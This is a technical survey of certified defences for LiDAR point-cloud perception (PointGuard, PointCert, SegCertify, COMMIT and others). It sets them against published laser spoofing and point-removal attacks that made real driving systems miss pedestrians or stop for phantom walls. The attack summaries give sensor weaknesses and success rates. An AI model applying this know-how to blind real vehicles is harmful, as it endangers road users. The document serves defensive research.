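Whether a PointGuard or PointCert certificate protects a vehicle depends on how many points the vehicle's LiDAR records on an object and how many of them an attacker can change. In 2019, researchers could inject about a hundred false points into a real sensor's output. By 2025, researchers could remove nearly all the points on a pedestrian while the sensor's car approached at 60 km/h.

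### How many points land on a car

A LiDAR sensor fires laser pulses in many directions and calculates a distance from the delay of each reflection. Each pulse, or beam, therefore usually produces at most one point along its path. Some sensors record a few returns per beam, for example from a window and the seat behind it.

Most of the early attack experiments used the Velodyne VLP-16, which has 16 lasers spaced 2° apart vertically and measures every 0.1° to 0.4° as it spins through a full circle (Cao, Zhou et al., 2019, *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*). It waits about 667 nanoseconds for each return, long enough for light to travel to an object 100 metres away and back.

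From 10 metres away, the back of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall covers about 10.3° by 8.6°. A sensor with finer spacing, 0.2° horizontally and 0.4° vertically, hits it with about 1,100 beams. Doubling the distance halves both angles and leaves a quarter of the points, so the count at d metres is about 111,000/d². Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, put the number of points on a real car 5 to 8 metres ahead at about 2,000. The formula gives the same count at 7.4 metres.

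The published certificates cover only a small share of a cloud. PointGuard's covers 30 modified points out of 2,048 (1.5%), and PointCert's covers 50 perturbed points out of 10,000 (0.5%). For the car, these shares are 16 and 5 points at 10 metres, and less than one point each at 50 metres.

The next table gives the largest number of modified points that each method could certify on this car if every vote agreed. The figures are for 16-point sub-clouds and 10,000 samples in PointGuard, and groups of about 25 points in PointCert.

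| Distance | Points on the car | PointGuard, at most | PointCert, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1,100 | 46 | 11 |
| 20 m | 277 | 11 | 2 |
| 30 m | 123 | 4 | 1 |
| 50 m | 44 | 1 | 0 |

### False points and missing points

LiDAR spoofing means firing laser pulses at a sensor so that it records reflections that never happened. Before 2019, experiments that controlled where the false points appeared had produced at most 10, in a single line. Cao and colleagues produced about 100, in a strip 8° wide, and could place 60 of them reliably. They added such points to recordings of real drives and ran the detector of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. Copying earlier patterns, moving them around the car and trying random shapes never produced a false obstacle. When they optimised the pattern against Apollo's own network, the detector reported an obstacle about 5 metres ahead in about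 75% of attempts.

Sun and colleagues injected up to 200 points within 10° and found that an attacker does not need to know the network. With 60 points, about 3% of what a real car returns at the same distance, their false cars fooled three kinds of detector more than 80% of the time. Detectors learn to accept a few dozen points as a car because a car partly hidden behind another may return no more than that. They then accept equally few points directly ahead, where nothing is hiding the car.

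Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, give a figure of about 200 points for a 2022 attack by Hallyburton and colleagues on systems that combine a camera with LiDAR. According to the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024), the *PLA-LiDAR* attack (Jin and colleagues, 2023) can create or hide an object by injecting thousands of points with a chosen shape and position.

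Other attacks remove points. The Physical Removal Attack, also from 2023, makes an object's points appear so close that the sensor's software discards them. It removed about 4,000 points from a VLP-16's output, enough to hide a pedestrian.

Sato and colleagues tested nine LiDAR models. On the VLP-16, they injected more than 6,000 points across more than 80°. Imitating a nearby car takes only about 2,000 points across 15°, so an attacker can reproduce the car's whole surface without exploiting any weakness in the detector. Each false point was off by about 10 centimetres along its beam, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans.

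The researchers could inject a shape of their choice on only one of the seven sensors in the table, the VLP-16. Newer models vary the timing of their pulses at random or mark them with a code, originally to keep nearby LiDARs from interfering with each other. The researchers could still fire pulses at random, which moves each affected point to a random distance along its beam and destroys the shape of whatever was there.

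| Sensor | Protection | Points injected | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | none | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | none, but fires two beams at once | 9,711 | 8,778 |
| Livox Horizon | random timing | 19,182 | about 19,200 |
| Robosense Helios | random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 |
| Intel L515 | random timing | 321 | about 206,000 |
| Ouster OS1-32 | random timing | 28 | 28 |
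| Hesai XT32 | coded pulses | 113 | 113 |

The figures for the OS1-32 are low because the researchers' laser did not match its unusual wavelength. In an outdoor test, random pulses hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for more than 10 seconds.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues moved the tests to a private road. A person drove a car with a Livox Horizon on its roof towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, while the attackers aimed a spoofer at the sensor from the roadside. At 60 km/h, the detector missed the pedestrian at least 96% of the time from 70 metres down to 20 metres, the braking distance at that speed. At shorter range, the attack's success rate fell to 85%.

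On the Hesai AT128, a newer sensor with coded pulses, the attack succeeded 100% of the time beyond 50 metres and 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres. But even without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time between 20 and 30 metres, so the attack had no clear effect at that distance.

The team also attacked a small vehicle driven by Autoware, another open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into it at 5 km/h. In a separate test at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a wall that did not exist.

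The table sums up the attacks on real sensors.

| Attack | Sensor | Points altered | Range and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, 2019 | VLP-16 | about 100 injected, 60 reliably | indoors, stationary |
| Sun and colleagues, 2020 | VLP-16 | up to 200 injected | 5 m, stationary |
| Hallyburton and colleagues, 2022 | VLP-16 | about 200 injected | 5 m, stationary |
| *PLA-LiDAR*, 2023 | not listed | thousands injected | 15 m, attacker driving alongside |
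| Physical Removal Attack, 2023 | VLP-16 | about 4,000 removed | 10 m, up to 5 km/h |
| Sato and colleagues, 2023 | VLP-16 | over 6,000 injected or removed | 10 m, stationary |
| Sato and colleagues, 2025 | VLP-32c | 248 to 1,016 injected | up to 60 m from the false wall, 60 km/h |
| Sato and colleagues, 2025 | Livox Horizon | 97% to 100% of a pedestrian's points removed | 20 to 70 m from the pedestrian, 60 km/h |

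### Objects placed on or near a car

An attacker can also change a point cloud without a laser. The survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes a specially shaped object that, when placed on a car's roof, hid the whole car from a LiDAR detector 80% of the time. This is apparently the attack that Tu and colleagues published in 2020. In 2021, Zhu and colleagues studied whether ordinary objects placed at well-chosen positions around a car could also hide it.

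An object half a metre wide and half a metre tall, 10 metres from the example sensor, returns about 100 points. If it sits above a car's roof, most of these beams would otherwise have hit nothing, so it mainly adds points. PointGuard could certify at most 48 added points on the 1,100-point car, so its certificate would not cover this object. Sensor protections do not help either, because the reflections come from a real object.

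### Where beams and certificates disagree

The certificates cover altered points anywhere in space, but a spoofing laser can place false points only along the sensor's beams. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* limits its attack to such positions, with at most one point recorded per beam. An attacker can therefore choose only the distance of the point on each altered beam.

A certificate could take advantage of this by hashing each point's beam number instead of its coordinates. PointCert counts a moved point twice because its new coordinates may hash to a different group. With beam numbers, a false return would stay in the same group as the real one it replaced. In the earlier example, with 300 votes for "chair" and 60 for "lamp", the certified number of replaced returns would rise from 60 to 120. This would require the beam number of every point, which many stored datasets leave out.

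In other respects, the certificates cover less than one would expect from their headline numbers. A false return often replaces a real one, so it counts as a modification, which is the hardest change to certify. Suppose an attacker overwrites 200 of the 277 beams that hit a car 20 metres away. If the false points land near the car, the attacker has modified 72% of the cloud, while PointGuard can certify at most 11 modified points. If they land far away, outside the region passed to the classifier, the attacker has deleted 200 points, while PointGuard can certify about 80 deletions.

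Physical attacks and ordinary occlusion also affect whole regions. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) describes attacks that disturb every point in a frustum, a wedge of space extending from the sensor, and reports that they are more powerful than attacks on a few points. Even with a unanimous vote, PointGuard can certify the deletion of only about 30% of a cloud, and PointCert 2%.

These limits are low partly because the certificates cover the deletion of any set of points, including scattered ones. Certifying only against the deletion of connected regions leaves far fewer cases to check. The 1,100 beams on the car at 10 metres form a grid of about 52 columns and 21 rows, which contains 318,318 rectangular blocks. A program could delete each block and run the classifier on the remaining points. If the label never changed for blocks of up to half the car, the result would be a deterministic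 certificate against any such gap. At 50 metres, the grid is about 10 by 4 and has 550 blocks. The certificate would not cover an attack that also leaves false points near the car.

A classifier cannot label an object that has lost all its points. An attack like the one on the pedestrian therefore requires a certificate that the detector will still report an object.

### Limiting the size of a cluster

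The defence of Denipitiyage and colleagues limits the radius of an added cluster instead of counting its points. A simpler scheme shows why this limit can be enough. Suppose the 1.8-metre width of the car is cut into 18 vertical strips of 10 centimetres, and each strip votes on the label. A cluster 10 centimetres across touches at most two strips, so it changes at most two votes, even if it contains 500 points. With PointCert's 400 hashed groups, 500 well-chosen points could change every vote. But a thin strip of a car is much harder to recognise than the same number of points spread over the whole car.

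A limit on the attack's size works better for small objects than for spoofing. The half-metre object could touch six of the 18 strips, so the correct label would need to lead by more than 12 votes. Spoofed points spread across 80° would touch all 18 strips.

### Shadows and motion

A solid object stops the beams that hit it, so the sensor records nothing in the region behind it, called the object's shadow. If an attacker creates a false car from 60 points, about 1,900 other beams pass through the place where the car would be and hit the road or a building behind it.

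Sun and colleagues built a check on this principle, called CARLO, which measures how much free space lies inside a detected object's box and where the points lie in the wedge of beams that crosses the box. CARLO cut the average success rate of spoofing to 5.5%. Sun and colleagues also designed a detector that first processes the cloud from the sensor's front view, which cut the rate to 2.3%. *Shadow-Catcher* (2020) also uses shadows to detect false objects.

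These are experimental results, but a simple rule of the same kind would give a guarantee. Suppose the program accepts a car 10 metres ahead only if at least 90% of the 1,100 beams directed at its back stop there. On an empty road, every unaltered beam passes through that spot, so the attacker must alter about 1,000 beams to create a car, whatever the neural network does. The rule would also reject real cars that are partly hidden or have large windows, so a practical version would need a lower threshold and a separate test for nearer objects that block the view.

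Both CARLO and the simple rule fail if the attacker can alter enough beams. Sun and colleagues assumed a limit of 200 points. With 6,000 points, an attacker can overwrite every beam that would have passed through the false car, which leaves a realistic shadow. Sato and colleagues therefore warn that defences based on this limit may no longer work. Shadow checks also detect only false objects and cannot restore a real one that has disappeared.

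*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) uses motion instead, because a real object moves plausibly from one scan to the next. The shifts Sato and colleagues measured suggest that this could work, though a more precise attacker would be harder to detect. If a false car's position varies by 35 centimetres independently in each scan, it typically changes by about 50 centimetres between scans. At ten scans per second, a supposedly stationary car would appear to jump back and forth at 5 metres per second.

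The vehicle's own motion provides another check. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used false points to cause errors in a vehicle's LiDAR-based position estimate. Their defence compares the estimate with readings from the vehicle's inertial sensors, which a laser does not affect. It detected the attacks and reduced the position error. Certificates for classifiers do not cover position errors.

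### Protections inside the sensor

Random timing is a good defence against false objects. Sato and colleagues simulated false cars at 15 distances and tested five detectors trained on KITTI. Without random timing, the attacks succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the detector. With the timing variation they had measured on five sensors, the average success rates fell to between 16% and 34%.

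The training data mattered even more. They tested five versions of one detector, PointPillars, each trained on a different dataset. With random timing, the average attack success rate was 10% for the version trained on Apollo's data and 100% for the one trained on nuScenes, which contains street scans from a sensor with only 32 rows of beams. The nuScenes version could detect a car from as few as 10 points. For a detector like this, a certificate against 10 added points would matter more than one against 50 on a dense ModelNet40 object.

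Coded pulses limited the attacker to about 100 points on the XT32 LiDAR. Success rates fell by only 3% for attacks that create a false car, because 100 points are usually enough, but by 63% for attacks that hide a real one, which need far more points.

By 2025, this protection had weakened. With some knowledge of the sensor's timing, Sato and colleagues removed 96% of the XT32's points and all of the AT128's within a window 20° wide and 16° tall. On the example sensor, such a window contains 4,000 beams, almost four times as many as hit the car at 10 metres. In an outdoor test with the XT32, the detector missed a real car 12 metres away 98% of the time over 15 seconds. Stronger codes are hard to add because they need more laser pulses, and the total light must stay safe for people's eyes.

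Removal attacks of this kind leave a distinctive random pattern, and Sato and colleagues recommend that vehicles check for it and respond safely, for example by slowing down. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) reports that existing countermeasures do not prevent failures such as missed pedestrians. Once the sensor has reduced each beam to a point, the cloud is nearly random noise and contains too little information to recover the scene. The paper therefore reconstructs the scene from the full waveform, the light signal that the sensor receives over time.

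Protecting the laser pulses may not be enough, because *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) manipulates a LiDAR's output with electromagnetic interference.

### Detectors in 2026

Better detectors still need certificates. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (July 2026), Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues attacked two older and two newer detectors by editing recorded street scans. Two of the four divide space into vertical columns called pillars, and two into small boxes called voxels. Average precision rewards finding objects and penalises false reports. The table gives its value without an attack and the percentage by which each attack reduced it for cars.

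| Detector, tested on nuScenes | Average precision, all objects | Points added | Points moved | Points deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (older, pillars) | 35.9 | 85.4% | 10.0% | 25.9% |
| PillarNeSt (newer, pillars) | 66.9 | 32.2% | 20.2% | 24.6% |
| CenterPoint (older, voxels) | 58.0 | 3.9% | 65.5% | 15.1% |
| FocalFormer3D (newer, voxels) | 70.5 | 7.8% | 38.9% | 20.6% |

Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that newer detectors are as vulnerable as older ones. The nuScenes results support this only partly, since each newer detector lost less to the attack that hurt its older counterpart most. The evidence is stronger on Waymo, which has denser scans. Moving points there reduced average precision for cars by 91.0% for the older CenterPoint and 88.5% for the newer FocalFormer3D.

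Most of the attacks did less damage to nearby objects, which have more points. Attacks that moved points were about equally effective at every distance, so a dense cloud does not protect against them. The one attack that did not use the network's internal details reduced average precision by less than 3% in most tests.

Training on corrupted scans can make detectors more robust to bad weather and sensor noise. In October 2026, Han, Shen and colleagues, in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, trained two detectors on a mixture of clean scans and scans with simulated rain, snow, noise, and added or missing points. Average precision on corrupted scans rose by a mean of 4.03 points, and the detectors also ran faster. These corruptions are random, so the gain may not carry over to an attacker who chooses which points to change.

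## Certificates for segmentation and object detection

Almost every certificate described so far protects one label for one isolated object. Segmentation networks label every point, and a vehicle's detector outputs a list of boxes. An attack can change some of these outputs and leave others alone, so a certificate must state which ones stay fixed.

### What a proof must cover

A point-wise certificate proves that one point keeps its label under every change of a stated kind and size. Point-wise certified accuracy is the share of all points that are both correctly labeled and certified. All certified points keep their labels at the same time under any permitted change, because each certificate covers every such change.

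A detector gives each box a position, size, heading, class and confidence score. Researchers compare a predicted box with the true one by intersection over union (IoU), the volume the boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. A box is certified if, under every permitted change, the detector still reports a box of the same class whose IoU with the true box is above a threshold such as 0.5. This rules out a missed object, but a complete certificate for a scene must also rule out false objects in empty places.

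### Part labels under rotation

Lorenz and colleagues used 3DCertify to certify a part segmentation PointNet on ShapeNet objects of 64 points. For rotations of up to 10 degrees in either direction about the vertical axis, they certified 95.7% of the correctly labelled points with DeepG3D bounds, 95.6% with the faster Taylor bounds, and only 32.2% with simple boxes around each point's possible positions.

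Larger clouds did little to reduce certification rates in the segmentation test. With 1,024 points, 95.5% of the correctly labelled points had certificates at ±5 degrees, whereas 3DCertify certified only 37.1% of correctly classified 1,024-point objects at ±3 degrees. The comparison is rough because only the segmentation test split the range of angles. Another likely reason for the gap is that a point's part label depends heavily on its own features, which do not pass through max pooling.

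Chu and colleagues certified part labels by voting over randomly rotated copies of the input. The table gives point-wise certified accuracy on 64-point ShapeNet objects. Chu and colleagues converted 3DCertify's certified ratios to get the figures shown for it.

| Change | TPC | 3DCertify |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation about the vertical axis, ±5° | 87.8% | 85.7% |
| Rotation about the vertical axis, ±10° | 86.1% | 84.8% |
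| Every rotation about the vertical axis | 70.8% | not reported |
| Shear of up to 0.2 | 86.1% | not reported |
| Twist of up to 180° | 74.5% | not reported |

The drop to 70.8% for all angles is much larger than in classification, where TPC lost about three percentage points between ±20 degrees and all angles. Points near the seam between two parts probably get divided votes.

When voting certifies each point with 99.9% confidence, a cloud of 2,048 points could contain about two false certificates on average.

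### SegCertify

SegCertify, the method in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, gives a confidence level for the whole cloud. It certifies small shifts of the points, measured by their total (ℓ2) length, in four steps:

1. Add random Gaussian noise to every coordinate, run the network on 100 noisy copies and note each point's most common label.
2. Run the network on 1,000 or more new copies and count how often each point gets that label.
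3. Test, for each point, whether the label's true vote share exceeds a threshold τ, such as 0.75.
4. Keep the labels that pass and abstain on the other points.

Every label that passes stays the same under any shift of total length up to σΦ⁻¹(τ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The program can abstain on unstable points because a single one would otherwise ruin the certificate for the whole cloud.

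The tests in step 3 use Holm's correction, which sorts the points from the strongest evidence to the weakest. With N points and a total error probability α, the strongest must pass at level α/N, the next at α/(N − 1), and so on until one fails. For 2,048 points and α = 0.1%, the strictest level is about 5 × 10⁻⁷. At τ = 0.75, a point tested at this level needs about 816 of 1,000 votes, only slightly more than the roughly 793 it would need if it were the only point tested. Testing the whole cloud takes no extra network runs because all the points share the same noisy copies.

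The next table gives results for 100 ShapeNet objects of 2,048 points each, using PointNet++ and σ = 0.25. Without noise or a defence, the same design labels 90% of points correctly, or 91% when it also receives surface normals.

| Threshold τ | Certified total shift | Certified accuracy | Abstentions | Certified accuracy with normals | Abstentions with normals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 62% | 32% | 78% | 16% |
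| 0.85 | 0.26 | 52% | 44% | 71% | 25% |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 41% | 56% | 62% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 20% | 78% | 39% | 60% |

The normals help partly because the experiment added no noise to them. The certificates in the last two columns therefore assume that an attacker cannot change the normals. For a real scan, a program estimates the normals from the points, so moving the points would change the normals and the certificates would not apply.

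A total shift of 0.17 allows each of the 2,048 points to move by only 0.004 if they all move equally. Certifying one object took 54 seconds with 1,000 copies and more than eight minutes with 10,000. SegCertify also reports 69% certified accuracy for three-axis rotations of up to 0.085 radians (about 5 degrees), but that figure depends on the false assumption that turns about different axes add up.

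### How many labels one attack can change

Point-wise certificates can understate how many of a cloud's labels an attack leaves unchanged. Suppose a cloud has 12 points in three regions of four, and each label depends only on the points in its own region. If altering one point can flip every label in its region, no label has a point-wise certificate against even one altered point. But one altered point affects only one region, so at least eight of the 12 labels stay the same under any such attack.

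A collective certificate generalizes this argument by bounding the number of labels that a single attack can change at once, without identifying which ones. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues proposed such certificates in 2021, mainly for graphs, where each node's label depends on its neighbourhood.

Suppose a LiDAR scan has 100,000 points, each point's label depends only on points within two metres, and no ball of that radius contains more than 1,000 points. Adding or deleting ten points could then change at most 10,000 labels, so at least 90% would stay the same.

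This works only if the network is local. In a PointNet, each label depends on features pooled from the whole cloud, so one added point can affect every label. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* makes the same objection to collective certificates for image segmentation, because modern networks commonly use information from the whole image. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) nevertheless describes a later smoothing method that improves on SegCertify by using local dependencies.

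### Median smoothing for boxes

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gave the first certified defence for image detectors. It runs the detector on noisy copies of an image and takes the median of each box coordinate. It does not use a majority vote because the detector rarely predicts exactly the same coordinate for different copies, and it does not use the average because an attack can move that a long way by making the detector return extreme values on a few copies.

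The proof turns each coordinate into yes-or-no questions. For any number y, "is the coordinate at most y?" is a two-label classifier, so the proof of Cohen and colleagues limits how far an attack can change the share of copies that answer yes. If the attack has length at most ε, the median after the attack lies between two percentiles of the original noisy outputs:

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

With the values that Chiang and colleagues used, ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, these are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If a box's left edge falls between 9.8 and 10.2 metres in the middle 85% of the noisy copies, no permitted attack can move the reported edge outside that range. (A real program uses slightly wider limits to allow for sampling error.)

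The limits on the edges then give a lowest possible IoU. For a flat box, checking the 16 combinations of highest and lowest positions of its four edges is enough. If a car measures 4 by 2 metres from above and each edge of its box can move by 0.25 metres, the worst case shrinks the box to 3.5 by 1.5 metres, with an IoU of 5.25/8 ≈ 0.66. This meets a threshold of 0.5 but not 0.7.

A detector's list of boxes can change in length and order from one noisy copy to the next, so the program must decide which boxes correspond. Chiang and colleagues group the boxes by class and by location in the image, then sort them by position within each group. They treat the class as one more number and certify it only when its upper and lower limits are equal. They run the whole detector on each noisy copy, including non-maximum suppression, the step that keeps the highest-scoring box and discards others that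 overlap it. Certifying that step directly would be hard, because a tiny change in two nearly equal scores can change which box is kept.

On 5,000 photographs from the COCO dataset, the undefended detector had an average precision of 48.7%. Median smoothing lowered this to 32.0%, and the certified average precision was 4.2%. The certified figure also accounts for false objects by counting every box that an attack might produce. The bound is probably very loose, because an actual attack on the smoothed detector lowered recall, the share of real objects found, by only 1.1%.

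### Camera and LiDAR together

Two methods certify systems that combine a camera with LiDAR. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, certified that a detector keeps finding the car in front when that car turns by up to 30 degrees either way or stands anywhere from 10 to 15 metres ahead. They add noise to both the image and the points and take medians. To cover every angle, they divide the range into steps of 0.1 degrees, certify each step with 1,000 noisy copies, and limit how much the image and the cloud can change within a step. If these changes are at most Mₓ for the image and Mₚ for the points, the percentiles shift by the amount that ε/σ gives above, with ε/σ replaced by

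√(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²)

where σₓ and σₚ are the noise levels for the two sensors. The rotation test takes 600,000 detector runs per scene.

The limits on Mₓ and Mₚ, and therefore the certificates, depend on the assumption that the largest change within a step occurs at its ends. Huang and colleagues checked this by experiment but did not prove it.

Each test used 62 simulated scenes from the CARLA driving simulator and a 95% confidence level. "Found" in the table means a certified confidence score above 0.8, and "well placed" means a certified IoU above 0.5. Without an attack, every detector scored 100% on both measures.

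| Detector | Sensors | Found, ±30° | Well placed, ±30° | Found, 10–15 m | Well placed, 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's headline figures for rotation, 100% for detection and 53.2% for IoU, come from different detectors. Only CLOCs has both detection and IoU certificates, and between 3% and 50% of its rotation scenes can have both. Its IoU certificates are loose, since the strongest attack in the paper left 98.4% of the boxes well placed.

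COMMIT certifies the detection of one car that is actually present, so it does not rule out false detections. Its theorem also assumes a fixed number of points, as all Gaussian smoothing of point clouds does, so it does not cover added or deleted points.

MMCert, by Wang and colleagues, covers altered measurements in a depth image rather than a point cloud. Its road segmentation test used the KITTI Road dataset, whose colour and depth images each have 375 × 1,242 pixels. The network labels each pixel as free road or not from a random sample of 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels. The certificate takes 100 such samples and uses Holm's correction, as SegCertify does. At every attack size tested, MMCert beat an earlier method that samples from both images pooled together.

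It covers only small attacks. By the published formula, a pixel on which all 100 samples agree keeps its label if an attacker changes up to about 17 pixels in each image, or up to about 175 depth pixels and no colour pixels. The second limit is higher because the samples contain few depth pixels. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend sampling less from the sensor that an attacker can alter more easily, which is the LiDAR if the attacker uses a spoofing laser.

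### Full scans with added or removed points

No published method seems to certify a LiDAR detector, or a network that segments whole outdoor scans, against added or removed points. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (April 2025), a survey, lists three smoothing certificates for point clouds: PointGuard, the rotation-aware method of Schuchardt and Günnemann, and 3DeformRS. In their point cloud experiments, the models classify single objects.

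For whole LiDAR scans, *Hi-ALPS* (2025) lists defences that come without proofs, such as checks for impossible shadows and for unusual distances between neighbouring beams. In July 2026 tests, Chandorkar and colleagues measured how much known attacks reduce a detector's precision, which gives upper bounds on robustness but no certificate.

PointCert's hashed voting, which certifies predictions against altered points, does not transfer directly because distant objects return so few points. A typical sensor receives about 44 points from a car 50 metres away. If a hash divides them among PointCert's 400 groups, only about 42 groups get any points, and nearly all of those get just one. A single point carries no information about shape. With five groups, each gets about nine points, but even a unanimous vote certifies only two added points.

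The next table applies the same calculation at other distances, with about nine points per group and every group voting for "car".

| Distance | Points on the car | Groups | Added points, at most | Modified points, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1,100 | 122 | 61 | 30 |
| 20 m | 277 | 30 | 15 | 7 |
| 30 m | 123 | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| 50 m | 44 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

In 2019 a spoofing laser could already place 60 points reliably, and only the car at 10 metres would withstand that many. These limits also assume that another program has separated the car's points from the rest of the scan, and the attacker could interfere with that step too.

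### Hiding a car or inventing one

A voting detector could skip the separation step. It could split the whole scan into 27 groups of points by hashing, run a detector on each group, and report a car wherever at least T of the 27 runs find one. A car with 277 points would have about ten points in each group.

An attacker must alter at least T groups to invent a car in an empty place where no group finds one, and at least 28 − T groups to hide a real car that all 27 groups find. With T = 14, the program withstands up to 13 altered groups in either case. The two limits always add up to 26, so raising T to 20 increases the limit for false cars to 19 but lowers the limit for hidden cars to 7.

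Ordinary detectors show a similar trade-off. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of simulated attacks that inject points or remove them from a sector of the scan, found that detectors that are more robust to injection tend to be less robust to removal (R² = 0.87). This is a correlation among existing detectors, whereas the limit of 26 applies to any network used in the vote.

Adding a camera can shift the trade-off between missed and false detections but does not remove it. If the vehicle reports an object whenever either sensor detects one, an attacker using only a laser can no longer hide a car that the camera detects, but can still make the vehicle report a car that isn't there.

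### The size of a scene

Random subsets small enough to give a certificate can leave very few points on an object. PointGuard's argument extends to box coordinates if the program takes the median of each coordinate over random subsets of the scan, because altering r of n points changes the share of yes answers by at most the chance that a subset contains an altered point. That chance must stay below one half. For 200 modified points in a 100,000-point scan, each subset can have at most about 346 points, and a car with 277 points would contribute about one of them. For ten modified points, each subset can have at most about 6,690 points, with about 19 on the car.

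An altered point anywhere in the scan counts against every object in it. If the detector's answer for each place depended only on points within a few metres, only the altered points nearby would count, as in a collective certificate. Many detectors divide the scene into a fixed grid of cells and process neighbouring cells together, which could provide this locality. Scaling or centring the whole scan would destroy it, and so could attention layers that compare distant objects. FocalFormer3D, one of the newer detectors that Chandorkar and colleagues attacked, has a transformer, and therefore attention, in its final stage.

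Grids make small shifts harder to certify. If the cells are 10 centimetres wide and Gaussian smoothing adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, about 60% of the points land in a different column of cells, so the base detector must learn to work with very blurred input. A bound propagation method must account for every point that might cross into another cell. These problems do not affect proofs based on hashed groups, because the points the attacker leaves alone do not move.

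A local, hashed detector would need a manageable amount of computation. Running it once on each of the 27 thinned scans covers every place in the scene, so ten scans per second would require 270 smaller runs per second. Accuracy would be harder to achieve, because each run must find a car from about ten points. Even if every run succeeded, the proof would cover at most 13 added or deleted points near the car, or six modified ones.
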